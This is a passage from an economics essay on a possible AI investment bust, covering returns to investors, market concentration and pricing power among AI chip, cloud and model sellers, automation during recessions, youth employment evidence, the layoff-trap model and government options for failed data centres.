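| Arnon's starting values, 2025 | $1.5 trillion | 44% | More than all |
| Illustration for 2026 | $5.1 trillion | 13% | 39% |

On Acemoglu's estimate, the investment makes little sense, because few businesses would adopt AI if they had to pay 82 percent of their savings for it. On the 2026 inputs, J.P. Morgan's target looks achievable and Bain's looks difficult. The table overstates the savings by treating the whole world like the United States, since AI saves less money where wages are low and more people do manual work. But it leaves out consumer spending on AI and any new products and discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in less than a fifth of J.P. Morgan's figure.

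The savings in the table would take perhaps ten years to arrive. If investors want 10 percent a year, income that starts five years late is worth only 62 percent as much to them. To make up for that delay, annual income of $650 billion would have to rise to about $1.05 trillion. The investors would also have to replace many of the chips before the full income arrived. AI could therefore raise productivity as much as its supporters expect, and the investors who paid for the first data centres could still lose their money.

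### Gains for customers, losses for investors

Investors can also lose money when the savings arrive on time. Suppose AI saves its users $1.5 trillion a year, and providing it costs $650 billion, including a normal return for investors. If competition holds the sellers' revenue to $400 billion, they fall $250 billion short of covering that cost, and investors bear the shortfall. Customers are $1.1 trillion better off after paying for the AI. Society therefore gains $850 billion a year, even though the companies that built the data centres may go bankrupt. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, makes a similar point about electricity, which benefited the industries that used it more than the one that sold it.

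If AI saved users only $500 billion and still cost $650 billion to provide, the build-out would waste $150 billion a year no matter how customers and investors divided the savings. In both cases, a bust would begin with falling share prices and unpaid loans. In the first case, though, customers would want to keep the data centres running, and a new owner who bought them cheaply could make a profit.

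Investors could also do well while society gained very little. Two shoe retailers might each pay $1 million a year for AI that writes more persuasive advertisements. If their campaigns cancelled each other out, they would sell the same number of shoes as before, and the AI company would have $2 million in annual revenue.

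## Whether AI sellers can keep the gains

When AI saves a business money, the price of the AI determines how much of the saving goes to the seller. AI companies' owners could become an oligarchy by selling AI only if their companies could charge well above cost for years without losing customers. Otherwise, as Carvalho points out, the gains from replacing workers would go to a much larger group of owners.

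### Chips, cloud, models and applications

The largest profits so far are in chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8 percent. After paying for research and other running costs, Nvidia kept $77.5 billion, or 67 cents of every dollar. Margins this high attract competitors, and Google already rents out chips of its own design. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That could be an early effect of competition, or just the cost of starting to produce a new generation of chips.

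Cloud computing is profitable too, though less so. Amazon's cloud business kept about 35 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2025. It has since lost market share, mainly to Google, according to estimates in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*. SpaceX, with 3 percent, and Anthropic, with 2 percent, entered the top ten for the first time.

Model developers sell much of their output through APIs, connections that let a customer's own software use a model. This market is becoming more concentrated, according to *2026* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The table compares the two markets. Its last column shows the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly would score 10,000 and four equal companies would score 2,500. US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

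| Market | Largest sellers in 2026 | Their shares in 2025 | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing worldwide | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 29%, 20%, 13% | About 1,350, down from 1,450 |
| Businesses' API spending | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 40%, 27%, 21% | About 4,100, up from 2,800 |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic. An earlier survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of businesses' AI spending at about 56 percent (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). The two surveys cover different periods and kinds of spending, but both show a market with very few large sellers.

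AI sellers are not yet making much profit. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a small operating loss in the first half of 2026, and that OpenAI lost far more in a quarter when it took in $10 billion. Menlo estimates that AI earns $1.70 in revenue for every dollar spent developing models, but the companies must also pay for the computing to serve customers.

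Coding is the model developers' most successful application. By Menlo's figures, sales of their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, which raised their share of the coding market from about a quarter to 71 percent. Sales of other companies' coding tools still nearly tripled, to $10 billion. Established software companies lead in some other fields, with 91 percent of the market for AI tools in IT and 68 percent in human resources.

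### What stopped the railroads from taking more

Kshirsagar argues that the owners of earlier infrastructure kept little of what their customers gained because they faced price regulation, knew little about their customers' businesses, and could not easily compete with them. He argues that none of these limits applies to AI. If he is right, AI companies might earn enough to justify their investment, but they would do so by keeping gains that earlier technologies spread widely.

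Kshirsagar is right that no regulator caps AI prices, whereas US railroads eventually had to charge "reasonable and just" rates. But AI companies charge mostly by quantity, much as a railroad charged an Iowa farmer by weight and distance. They sell tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If two firms each buy a billion tokens at $5 per million, both pay $5,000, even if one earns $1 million from them and the other earns $10,000. To take more from the first firm, the seller needs a way to charge it a higher price.

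Some contracts give a supplier a share of its customer's revenue. Under terms that the AI Now Institute described in 2025, Microsoft received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue as well as payment for computing.

AI companies can also learn much more about their customers than a railroad could. Kshirsagar contrasts this with ordinary cloud computing, such as Netflix running its own software on Amazon's servers. He describes a company that buys answers from a model as "renting cognition", and the seller can see what that customer asks for. OpenAI and Anthropic have long promised business customers not to train models on their data by default. But either company could keep that promise and still notice that thousands of customers use its model to prepare tax returns, then launch a tax service. A customer can reveal less by running an open-weight model on rented chips, because the chips' owner mostly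 sees how busy they are.

Kshirsagar's argument is strongest where AI companies compete with their own customers. Anthropic sells its models to companies that make coding tools, and it also makes its own coding tool, Claude Code. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic restricted access for one of those companies, Windsurf, after news that a competitor of Anthropic might buy it. Anthropic also said at the time that its computing capacity was limited. Windsurf could still offer other companies' models, but its users lost direct access to Anthropic's, which many of them preferred. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes banning model developers from unjustly giving competitors worse prices, speed or service.

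Kshirsagar also describes model developers as subordinate to the cloud companies that finance them. That description fits 2026 less well, at least for Anthropic. It buys computing from two competitors, Google and Amazon, and had $131 billion in hand before its IPO, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### DeepSeek and the fall in prices

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that was comparable to OpenAI's latest but had needed far less computing to train. Nvidia's shares soon fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, cutting its market value by $589 billion. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips and that nobody could charge much for a model that others could copy so cheaply.

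Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's shares rose the same day. According to the AI Now Institute, they rose because cheaper models help companies that already have customers, software and data centres. If Meta can buy or copy a good model for very little, it can improve its advertising for less money. Cheap models could therefore move profits from model developers to platforms without making AI cheaper for the platforms' customers.

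Few Western businesses switched to DeepSeek. By mid-2025 it had 1 percent of enterprise use, according to Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*. DeepSeek's R1 saw little commercial use, but newer open models do a lot of paid coding work, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up* by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 calculated that the price of using a model that scored as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99 percent.

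Prices for the best models have fallen as well. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cut some API prices roughly in half, and Anthropic estimated in its filing that this reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026). Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in the latest month, while their spending on AI rose by 1.65 percent. If all that spending had been on tokens, they would have bought about 29 percent more of them. A shift to cheaper models can also lower the average price, but the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly in October, to 69.5 percent.

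AI sellers may have pricing power even though their prices are falling, because their costs are falling too. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $6 to produce. If the price falls to $5 and the cost to $1, the seller's margin doubles from 40 to 80 percent.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit what the leading AI sellers can charge if they are nearly as good as the sellers' own models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a proprietary model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

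Open models still trail closed ones, but the gap has not steadily widened. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform, since developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

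A lead of a few months can still be worth paying for. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A coding task that produces 100,000 tokens would cost $1 with Kimi and $2 with Claude. If Claude's answer took a programmer who costs $90 an hour one minute less to check, the extra dollar would save the employer $1.50 of the programmer's time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, so closed models compete on price too.

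Open models account for 19 percent of usage in Menlo's survey but only 4 percent of spending. Customers on those figures pay more than five times as much for a closed model as for the same amount of use of an open one. Brookings cites similar findings by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, and Wheeler blames closed providers for locking developers in. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the gap to the best closed models, which keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task drops sharply, but by then some customers have moved on to harder ones. The spending figures may understate open models' importance, because a company that runs one on its own chips pays no model developer.

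This kind of pricing power lasts only as long as the leader keeps improving, and it is weaker for simple work. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper, faster models, and its share of the AI spending he could assign to a department grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

### How often customers change supplier

Switching costs are the money, time and trouble it takes a customer to move to a competitor. They can let a company charge more than competitors whose products are just as good. Suppose someone expects to use an AI assistant for two more years and would pay $120 to avoid teaching a new one about their life. Their current supplier can charge up to $5 a month more than an equally good rival before switching becomes worthwhile. The rival could win them over by offering $120 of free service or a tool that copies their history across.

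Switching AI suppliers is often technically easy for businesses. Many suppliers copy OpenAI's API, so a programmer may need to change little more than a web address, a key and a model's name. The company still has to test whether the new model does its work properly and may need another security review. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must keep paying for the computing it has ordered, even though its customers can mostly leave at any time.

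Few firms switch AI suppliers. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 150 technical leaders, in which 11 percent had changed supplier in the previous year, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 percent had changed nothing.

But market shares have moved much faster than that figure suggests. OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50 percent in late 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025, by Menlo's count, and Google's share of API spending more than halved over the following year. One reason is that firms can add a supplier without dropping the old one, then quickly move their next project to whichever is cheaper. In Kharazian's data, 44.8 percent of businesses pay Anthropic, 40.6 percent pay OpenAI and 56.8 percent pay for any AI at all, so at least 28.6 percent pay both, or at least half of those that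 pay for AI.

The largest customers probably have the most choice. One percent of the businesses in Kharazian's data account for 80 percent of what the group pays OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that 1 percent are technology, finance and technical-services companies, which have engineers who can compare models and budgets large enough to bargain with.

None of this tests Varoufakis's prediction that people will find leaving a personal assistant as painful as a divorce. A company's accountants can insist on a cheaper supplier, but a lonely person may have nobody pushing them to switch. However, the company that owns an assistant can collect cloud rent only if sellers cooperate, and Rike and Buchanan report that United Airlines, eBay and others are moving to block AI agents. A travel assistant that can't book United flights is less useful to both the traveller and the company that owns it.

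### Prices after a bust

A bust could remove one of the few large model developers. If OpenAI failed and the other sellers gained its customers' API spending in proportion to their present shares, Anthropic's share would rise from 55 to 80 percent. In a bust, investors would also stop covering the losses of other developers, who would then have to raise prices or cut costs. John Dinsdale, the analyst whose cloud estimates Haranas reports, expects many of the newer cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

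At first, though, prices would probably fall. Suppose a company must pay $100 million a month for computing and its customers need only half of that capacity. Serving another customer would cost almost nothing extra, so the company would do better to sell cheaply than to leave chips idle. Anthropic's and OpenAI's huge computing commitments would put them in this position if demand dropped. Nvidia would be under similar pressure, because by October it had $390 billion of supply commitments, more than three times its revenue for the quarter.

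Prices could rise later, once some sellers had closed and the surviving ones had let their surplus contracts expire, but open-weight models would limit the increase. If a free model could do a task for $1 on rented chips, the seller of a closed model could charge more than that only for whatever its model did better. A bust that slowed the leaders could shrink that advantage, since an open developer that kept working at the recent pace would need only a few months to catch up.

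But somebody would have to pay for that work. Amazon has a reason to give models away, because people who use them may rent its computers. Nvidia can profit similarly by selling chips, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Moonshot is outside the US financial system, though an American bust could still reduce its funding or sales. If open models survived mainly because cloud and chip companies paid for them, customers would pay less for models, but those companies might recover the difference by charging more for computing.

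### The price rise that would settle it

The clearest sign of lasting pricing power would be a price rise that customers accepted when they had good alternatives. If Anthropic raised the price of an unchanged model by 20 percent in 2028, while computing was plentiful, and still had nearly all its business a year later, that would be strong evidence for Kshirsagar's argument. If customers moved their work to Google or to an open model, and Anthropic had to reverse the increase, the missing limits he describes would matter much less than he thinks. A price rise during a chip shortage would be poor evidence either way, because even sellers in a competitive market charge more when supplies run short.

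Market shares would help show whether AI sellers were keeping the gains, but only alongside margins, because a developer with 80 percent of the market and no profit might be charging too little. If two developers kept more than 80 percent of API spending for several years after a bust while their gross margins rose, they would be keeping a growing part of the gains. Their lead over open models should also widen, perhaps to more than a year on private tests. If the lead stayed at three or four months, they could charge a high price for any new ability only for a short time.

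The margins of chip and cloud companies are worth tracking alongside AI prices and model developers' margins. If the price of a given level of AI ability kept falling and Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75 to 50 percent, customers would probably be getting most of the benefit. If model developers' margins fell while Nvidia's and Amazon's held steady or rose, competition between models would have changed which sellers profited.

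## Whether a downturn would speed up automation

Employers who lose sales in a recession look for ways to save money, and AI could be one of the cheapest. A bust could therefore speed up automation even while it ruined some of the companies that sell AI. It could also slow automation by making new systems harder to finance or workers cheaper to employ.

### The cost of a two-hour task

A firm saves money by automating a task when

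price of AI + cost of checking its work < cost of the worker

Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour takes two hours to write a report, so the report costs $60. An AI system can write it for $20, and somebody then spends half an hour checking it, which costs $15. The total is $35, so the firm automates. If the price of AI triples, the total rises to $75 and the firm goes back to the employee.

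| Situation | Worker | AI plus checking | Saving from automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $35 | $25 |
| AI price triples | $60 | $75 | −$15 |
| AI price halves | $60 | $25 | $35 |
| Wages fall by 10% | $54 | $33.50 | $20.50 |
| Checking takes 90 minutes | $60 | $65 | −$5 |

Lower wages have a limited effect on this choice, partly because they also reduce the cost of checking the AI's work. If the AI costs $20, the hourly cost of labour would have to fall below $13.33 for the employee to be cheaper, and wages rarely fall that far in a recession. AI prices could change much more, probably falling at first and perhaps rising later.

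Many firms also have to spend money before they can automate. Suppose this firm needs 1,000 reports a year, so automation would save it $25,000 a year. It must first spend $100,000 on connecting the AI to its records and retraining staff, and the system will last five years. If the firm borrows the money at 5 percent and repays it in equal yearly instalments over that time, it pays about $23,100 a year, which is less than it saves. At 15 percent it pays about $29,800 and loses money. It would also lose money at 5 percent if a recession cut the number of reports to 800. A bust would therefore favour AI that a firm can start using within a week for a monthly fee over AI that needs a large project first.

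Borrowing costs do not always fall when AI shares do. According to Xinhua, investors on 4 December saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week, and expected two more increases in 2027. The Fed would probably cut rates in a deep recession, but lenders might still charge weaker firms more.

### Routine jobs and recessions

If automation already saves money, a firm has no obvious reason to wait for a recession to automate. Hershbein and Kahn (2016) review several explanations in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change*. Reorganising takes people away from serving customers, which loses fewer sales when demand is low. Managers who pursued growth during the boom turn to cutting costs. Some older, less productive firms close, and newer ones that need fewer people take their place.

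The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found evidence that job losses do cluster in this way. They compared US employment in routine occupations, which mostly follow set procedures such as filing or operating a machine, with employment in less routine ones across several decades of recessions and recoveries. Roughly nine-tenths of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared within about a year of a recession. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007 to 2009, output recovered well before employment did, and this "jobless recovery" was confined to routine occupations.

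The 2001 recession is the most relevant of the three, because it followed the dot-com bust. Employers kept cutting routine jobs even though many of the companies selling them technology were in trouble. But China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of that year, and American factories lost many jobs to imports, so technology did not cause all of the job losses.

Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, reasoned that if technology had caused America's jobless recoveries, they should also appear in other rich countries, which were buying the same computers and robots. They studied 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries in 17 countries. Output recovered more slowly after the recent recessions than after earlier ones, but employment recovered no more slowly. Industries with more routine work, or more exposure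 to robots, did not regain jobs more slowly than others.

That finding seriously weakens the idea that technology makes recoveries jobless everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the idea that American firms delay job cuts until recessions, because Graetz and Michaels measured how fast employment recovered, not when employers cut particular jobs. American employers can usually dismiss people more easily than European employers can, which might explain part of the difference.

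### Job advertisements after 2007

Employers can also change a job without abolishing it. Hershbein and Kahn looked for this in nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared US metropolitan areas that the 2007 to 2009 recession hit hard with areas it hit less. A national trend, such as better software, should affect both kinds of area, so a difference that appeared after the recession would suggest that the recession had changed what employers wanted.

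In hard-hit areas, job advertisements became about 5 percentage points (16 percent) more likely to list requirements for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to list requirements for cognitive or computer skills. Most of the difference remained in 2015, when local job markets had largely recovered. Firms in the hard-hit areas also bought more personal computers, and the firms that invested most were more likely to have raised their requirements.

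Routine manual workers, such as machine operators, were more likely to lose their jobs in hard-hit areas, and employment in those occupations stayed low. Among clerks, administrators and salespeople, employment did not fall relative to the same occupations elsewhere and relative wages rose slightly, but employers wanted more skilled people. An AI recession could affect office work in the same way. Firms might keep the job title but ask one person to do more with software, and some clerks might no longer qualify.

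Employers may also raise their requirements because they have more applicants to choose from. When 200 people apply for a receptionist's job, asking for a degree is an easy way to shorten the list. *Upskilling* (2020), by the economists Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, tested this partly by using troop withdrawals, which sent many people into the job market for reasons unrelated to local employers' technology. They concluded that the larger supply of unemployed workers explained 18 to 25 percent of the increase in skill requirements between 2007 and 2010. Technology is one of several possible explanations for the rest.

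In *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession*, Blair and Deming found that the share of vacancies requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 60 percent between 2007 and 2019. Workers were becoming scarcer for much of that time, so a surplus of applicants doesn't fully explain the increase. This supports Hershbein and Kahn's view that the change was permanent, but it also suggests employers did not need a recession to keep raising their requirements.

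The studies make it likely that a recession would bring forward some automation in the United States, but give little reason to expect automation that would never have happened otherwise. None of them covers a technology as easy to adopt as a chatbot, and a firm that can start automating without a large reorganisation has less reason to wait until business is slow.

### Young workers and the jobs nobody advertises

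The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They first published the study in August 2025 and extended it in August 2026 with data up to June.

In the two fifths of occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 10 percent in other occupations. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the other by June 2026, a gap of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

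The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused this. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies or account for higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT. Their sample contains only firms present throughout, and it overrepresents large ones. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. The gap is also smaller in national surveys.

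One such survey shows no effect on graduates' unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

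Both results could be right. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café is missing from a software firm's payroll but is not unemployed. A fall in junior hiring may also be too small to show up in a national survey. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on employment at their firms either, although a manager might not count a job the firm never advertised as an effect of AI.

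Hiring is usually one of the first things firms cut in a recession. If AI already lets them manage with fewer beginners, they could stop recruiting them for a year or two, give the work to AI and senior staff, and find that they didn't need to start again. They would save money without laying anyone off, but ten years later they might have few experienced people to promote.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

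Companies increasingly give AI as the reason for job cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Block's cuts and news reports that employers laid off more than 100,000 technology workers in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in more than half the cases.

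A company's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, because investors would rather hear that it has become more efficient than that it overhired or that sales are poor. AI has caused a layoff only if the firm would have kept the worker without it. Suppose a call centre with 500 staff loses a client and dismisses 100 workers. If the remaining 400 answer a fifth fewer calls in total than the 500 did, the lost client explains the cuts. If they use AI to answer as many calls as before, the technology is a much better explanation. Some firms also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI spending causes job losses even if no AI system takes over the work.

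Workers rarely say that AI took their jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent believed AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement. That 3 percent is only about 38 people, but the same share of the whole US workforce would be roughly 5 million. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for fewer than one in ten of those job losses since the start of 2023. Workers can be wrong about why they lost a job, and they can't report jobs they were never offered.

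A recession would make the effects of automation harder to measure. Sales would fall while firms were adopting AI, and managers could attribute job cuts to whichever cause made them look better.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms could automate so much that they hurt their own profits. Laid-off workers spend less, and some of that lost spending would have gone to their former employer's competitors. Each firm keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only part of the lost sales.

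Suppose ten similar firms each employ people at $100 a day, and AI can do one job at each firm for $60. A firm that automates the job saves $40 a day. The worker replaces a quarter of the lost wage with other income and so loses $75. If the worker would have spent 80 percent of that on the ten firms' products, the firms together lose $60 in sales, or $6 each. A firm that automates alone is therefore $34 better off, so it goes ahead. But if all ten firms automate, each saves $40 and loses $60 in sales, which leaves it $20 worse off.

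In general, a firm starts to automate when

N > ℓ/s, where ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

N is the number of firms and s is the saving on each automated task. The lost demand, ℓ, depends on the wage w, the share η of that wage that displaced workers replace, and the share λ of their income that they spend on these firms' products. In the example, ℓ/s is 60/40, or 1.5, so even two competing firms would automate, but a single firm would not because it would bear all $60 of the lost demand.

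Each firm gains $34 by automating, whatever the others do, so every firm could foresee the problem and still automate. In a fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms automate only some of them. With one set of illustrative numbers, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

A recession would make the trap worse. If displaced workers could find no other income, the firms' combined loss on each job would rise from $60 to $80, but each firm's share would rise only from $6 to $8, so all ten would still automate. Each would end up $40 worse off instead of $20.

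Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would not change firms' decisions. It would give people more to spend, but a firm that automated would still gain the same $34. A tax on profits doesn't help either. At a rate of 25 percent, the firm would still gain $25.50 by automating. Retraining does help, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. Giving workers shares in the firms' profits helps a little.

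Only a tax on automation itself removes the problem completely. The right rate is the part of the loss that falls on competitors, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $54 in the example. A firm that automated would save $40 but pay $54 in tax and lose $6 in sales, so it would keep the worker. If AI could do the job for $20, the firm would save $80 and automate despite the tax. In the model, this is the right outcome because the firms as a group would gain. In practice, a tax office would have to decide what counts as an automated task, and firms could move the work abroad.

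The weakest assumption in the basic version of the model is probably that the firms' owners spend nothing on the firms' products and that the $60 a day a firm pays for AI is never spent again. In reality, the people who receive that $60 would spend some of it. In a later version, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits, which makes the problem smaller, but they don't trace the payments for AI.

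The argument also depends on the ten firms selling a large share of what their workers buy. That might be true of all the businesses in a country taken together, but an insurance company that dismisses a clerk loses hardly any insurance sales. In the basic model, production does not fall. The firms sell the same quantity at lower prices, so people who keep their jobs can buy more. The model shows how competition could reduce profits and wages in money terms, but it does not show that competition would cause a depression.

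Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that job losses have not reached the scale the trap requires. They suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs and falling profits occur together, especially those with many competitors, such as customer support.

### A crash caused by AI's success

The most widely read version of this fear is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026 by the investment research firm CitriniResearch. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. AI has met expectations, and companies use it to replace office workers, put the savings into more AI, and then replace more workers.

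One company in the scenario used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen, so it can keep buying AI in a recession, which is why CitriniResearch sees "no natural brake". A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber and earns $45,000. Because well-paid people account for so much of the country's spending, shops and restaurants suffer next. Loans to software companies go bad, and lenders begin to worry about mortgages that were safe when they made them.

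In CitriniResearch's crash scenario, AI companies' sales keep growing while everyone else's shrink. In a bust caused by AI's failure, by contrast, AI companies and their suppliers lose sales first, and employers elsewhere have less reason to automate because the technology has disappointed them.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that if every company tried to automate at once, they would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would slow automation. In the report-writing example, that would happen once AI cost more than $45. Citadel also argued that a lasting collapse in spending would require almost complete replacement of workers, no response from governments and very little new investment. The slowing effect was not obvious in the autumn of 2026, when chip rents rose but Ramp's customers paid less for each token.

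Economists also object that the money workers lose goes to other people, who spend some of it. In CitriniResearch's example, workers lose $30 million. Half goes to AI suppliers and half to the company's owners or, through lower prices, its customers. Suppose the workers would have spent 90 percent of the $30 million and the new recipients spend 60 percent. Spending then falls by $9 million, rather than the $27 million it would fall if the recipients spent nothing, and lower interest rates could persuade other people to borrow and spend more. CitriniResearch answers that cutting rates would not stop AI from doing a product manager's job for $200 a month. That is true, and it is a reason to expect the product manager to stay poor, but an economy can avoid a crash while many of its workers do badly.

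In the scenario, the yield on ten-year US government bonds starts to fall in late 2026, from 4.3 percent to 3.2 percent, as investors foresee weaker spending. The actual yield on 4 December was 5.02 percent. Unemployment was 4 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025, although James Knightley of ING pointed out that it had fallen more because people left the workforce than because they found jobs. CitriniResearch did not expect high unemployment until later, so these figures are stronger evidence against its timetable than against its argument.

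The worst case for workers might be a bust in which investors had overpaid for AI that still worked. Sellers with idle data centres would cut their prices just as employers with falling sales were looking for savings. If the price fell from $20 to $10 a report, the firm in the first example would save $35 per report, and the employee who used to write them would have to look for work in a recession.

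## What governments and voters might do after a crash

When a company goes bankrupt, its assets usually go to the highest bidder. A government can change that by lending the company enough to survive, blocking a takeover or buying the assets itself. Politicians could therefore decide who owns much of the AI industry after a crash, and who pays for its losses.

### Four ways to handle a failed data centre

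Suppose a company borrows $8 billion towards a $10 billion data centre. A bust cuts the site's value to $4 billion, and the company can't repay its lenders.

If the government does nothing, the lenders sell the site for $4 billion, perhaps to a hyperscaler, and lose the rest of what they lent. The government could instead give the company $4 billion to repay half the loans, which would let the shareholders keep the site. It could give the same $4 billion in exchange for 80 percent of the shares. Or it could let the company fail and buy the site from the lenders for $4 billion.

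| Response | Owner afterwards | Lenders' loss | Public's result if the site recovers to $9 billion | Public's result if it stays at $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | Highest bidder | $4 billion | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |
| Rescue without conditions | Existing shareholders | None | Loses $4 billion | Loses $4 billion |
| Rescue in return for shares | Public 80%, existing shareholders 20% | None | Breaks even | Loses $4 billion |
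| Public purchase | Public | $4 billion | Gains $5 billion | Breaks even |

Buying the site is a better deal for the public than either rescue, because a rescue uses public money to cover the lenders' losses. But a purchase doesn't stop those losses from spreading to other companies. It could also become a partial rescue. If the government's bid raised the price to $6 billion, the lenders would receive an extra $2 billion.

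Governments don't always profit from taking shares in the companies they rescue. After the 2008 crisis, the US government made about $23 billion on its rescue of the insurer AIG and lost about $11 billion on General Motors.

A government can also help a company without spending anything. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Bubble, Financial Risk* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute calls this a covert bailout, a term he takes from the law professor Cheryl Block. His main example is the US airline industry. Airlines received open support after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and when that wasn't enough, regulators let them merge. This later led to higher prices and worse service for passengers. If officials let a hyperscaler take over a failing AI developer, they could truthfully say that taxpayers had paid nothing.

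### The case for a rescue

The financial case for a rescue is that lenders' losses could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. When the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, other financial firms stopped trusting each other and the crisis became much worse. If data centre losses threatened several banks or life insurers at once, a rescue might cost less than the recession it prevented.

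This is a better argument for supporting banks and insurers than for supporting AI companies. A government could protect life insurance customers while letting a neocloud's shareholders lose everything. Ramzanali also opposes rescuing the financial firms, a position that would be hard to maintain in a panic. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9 percent that day. Four days later, the House approved an amended version.

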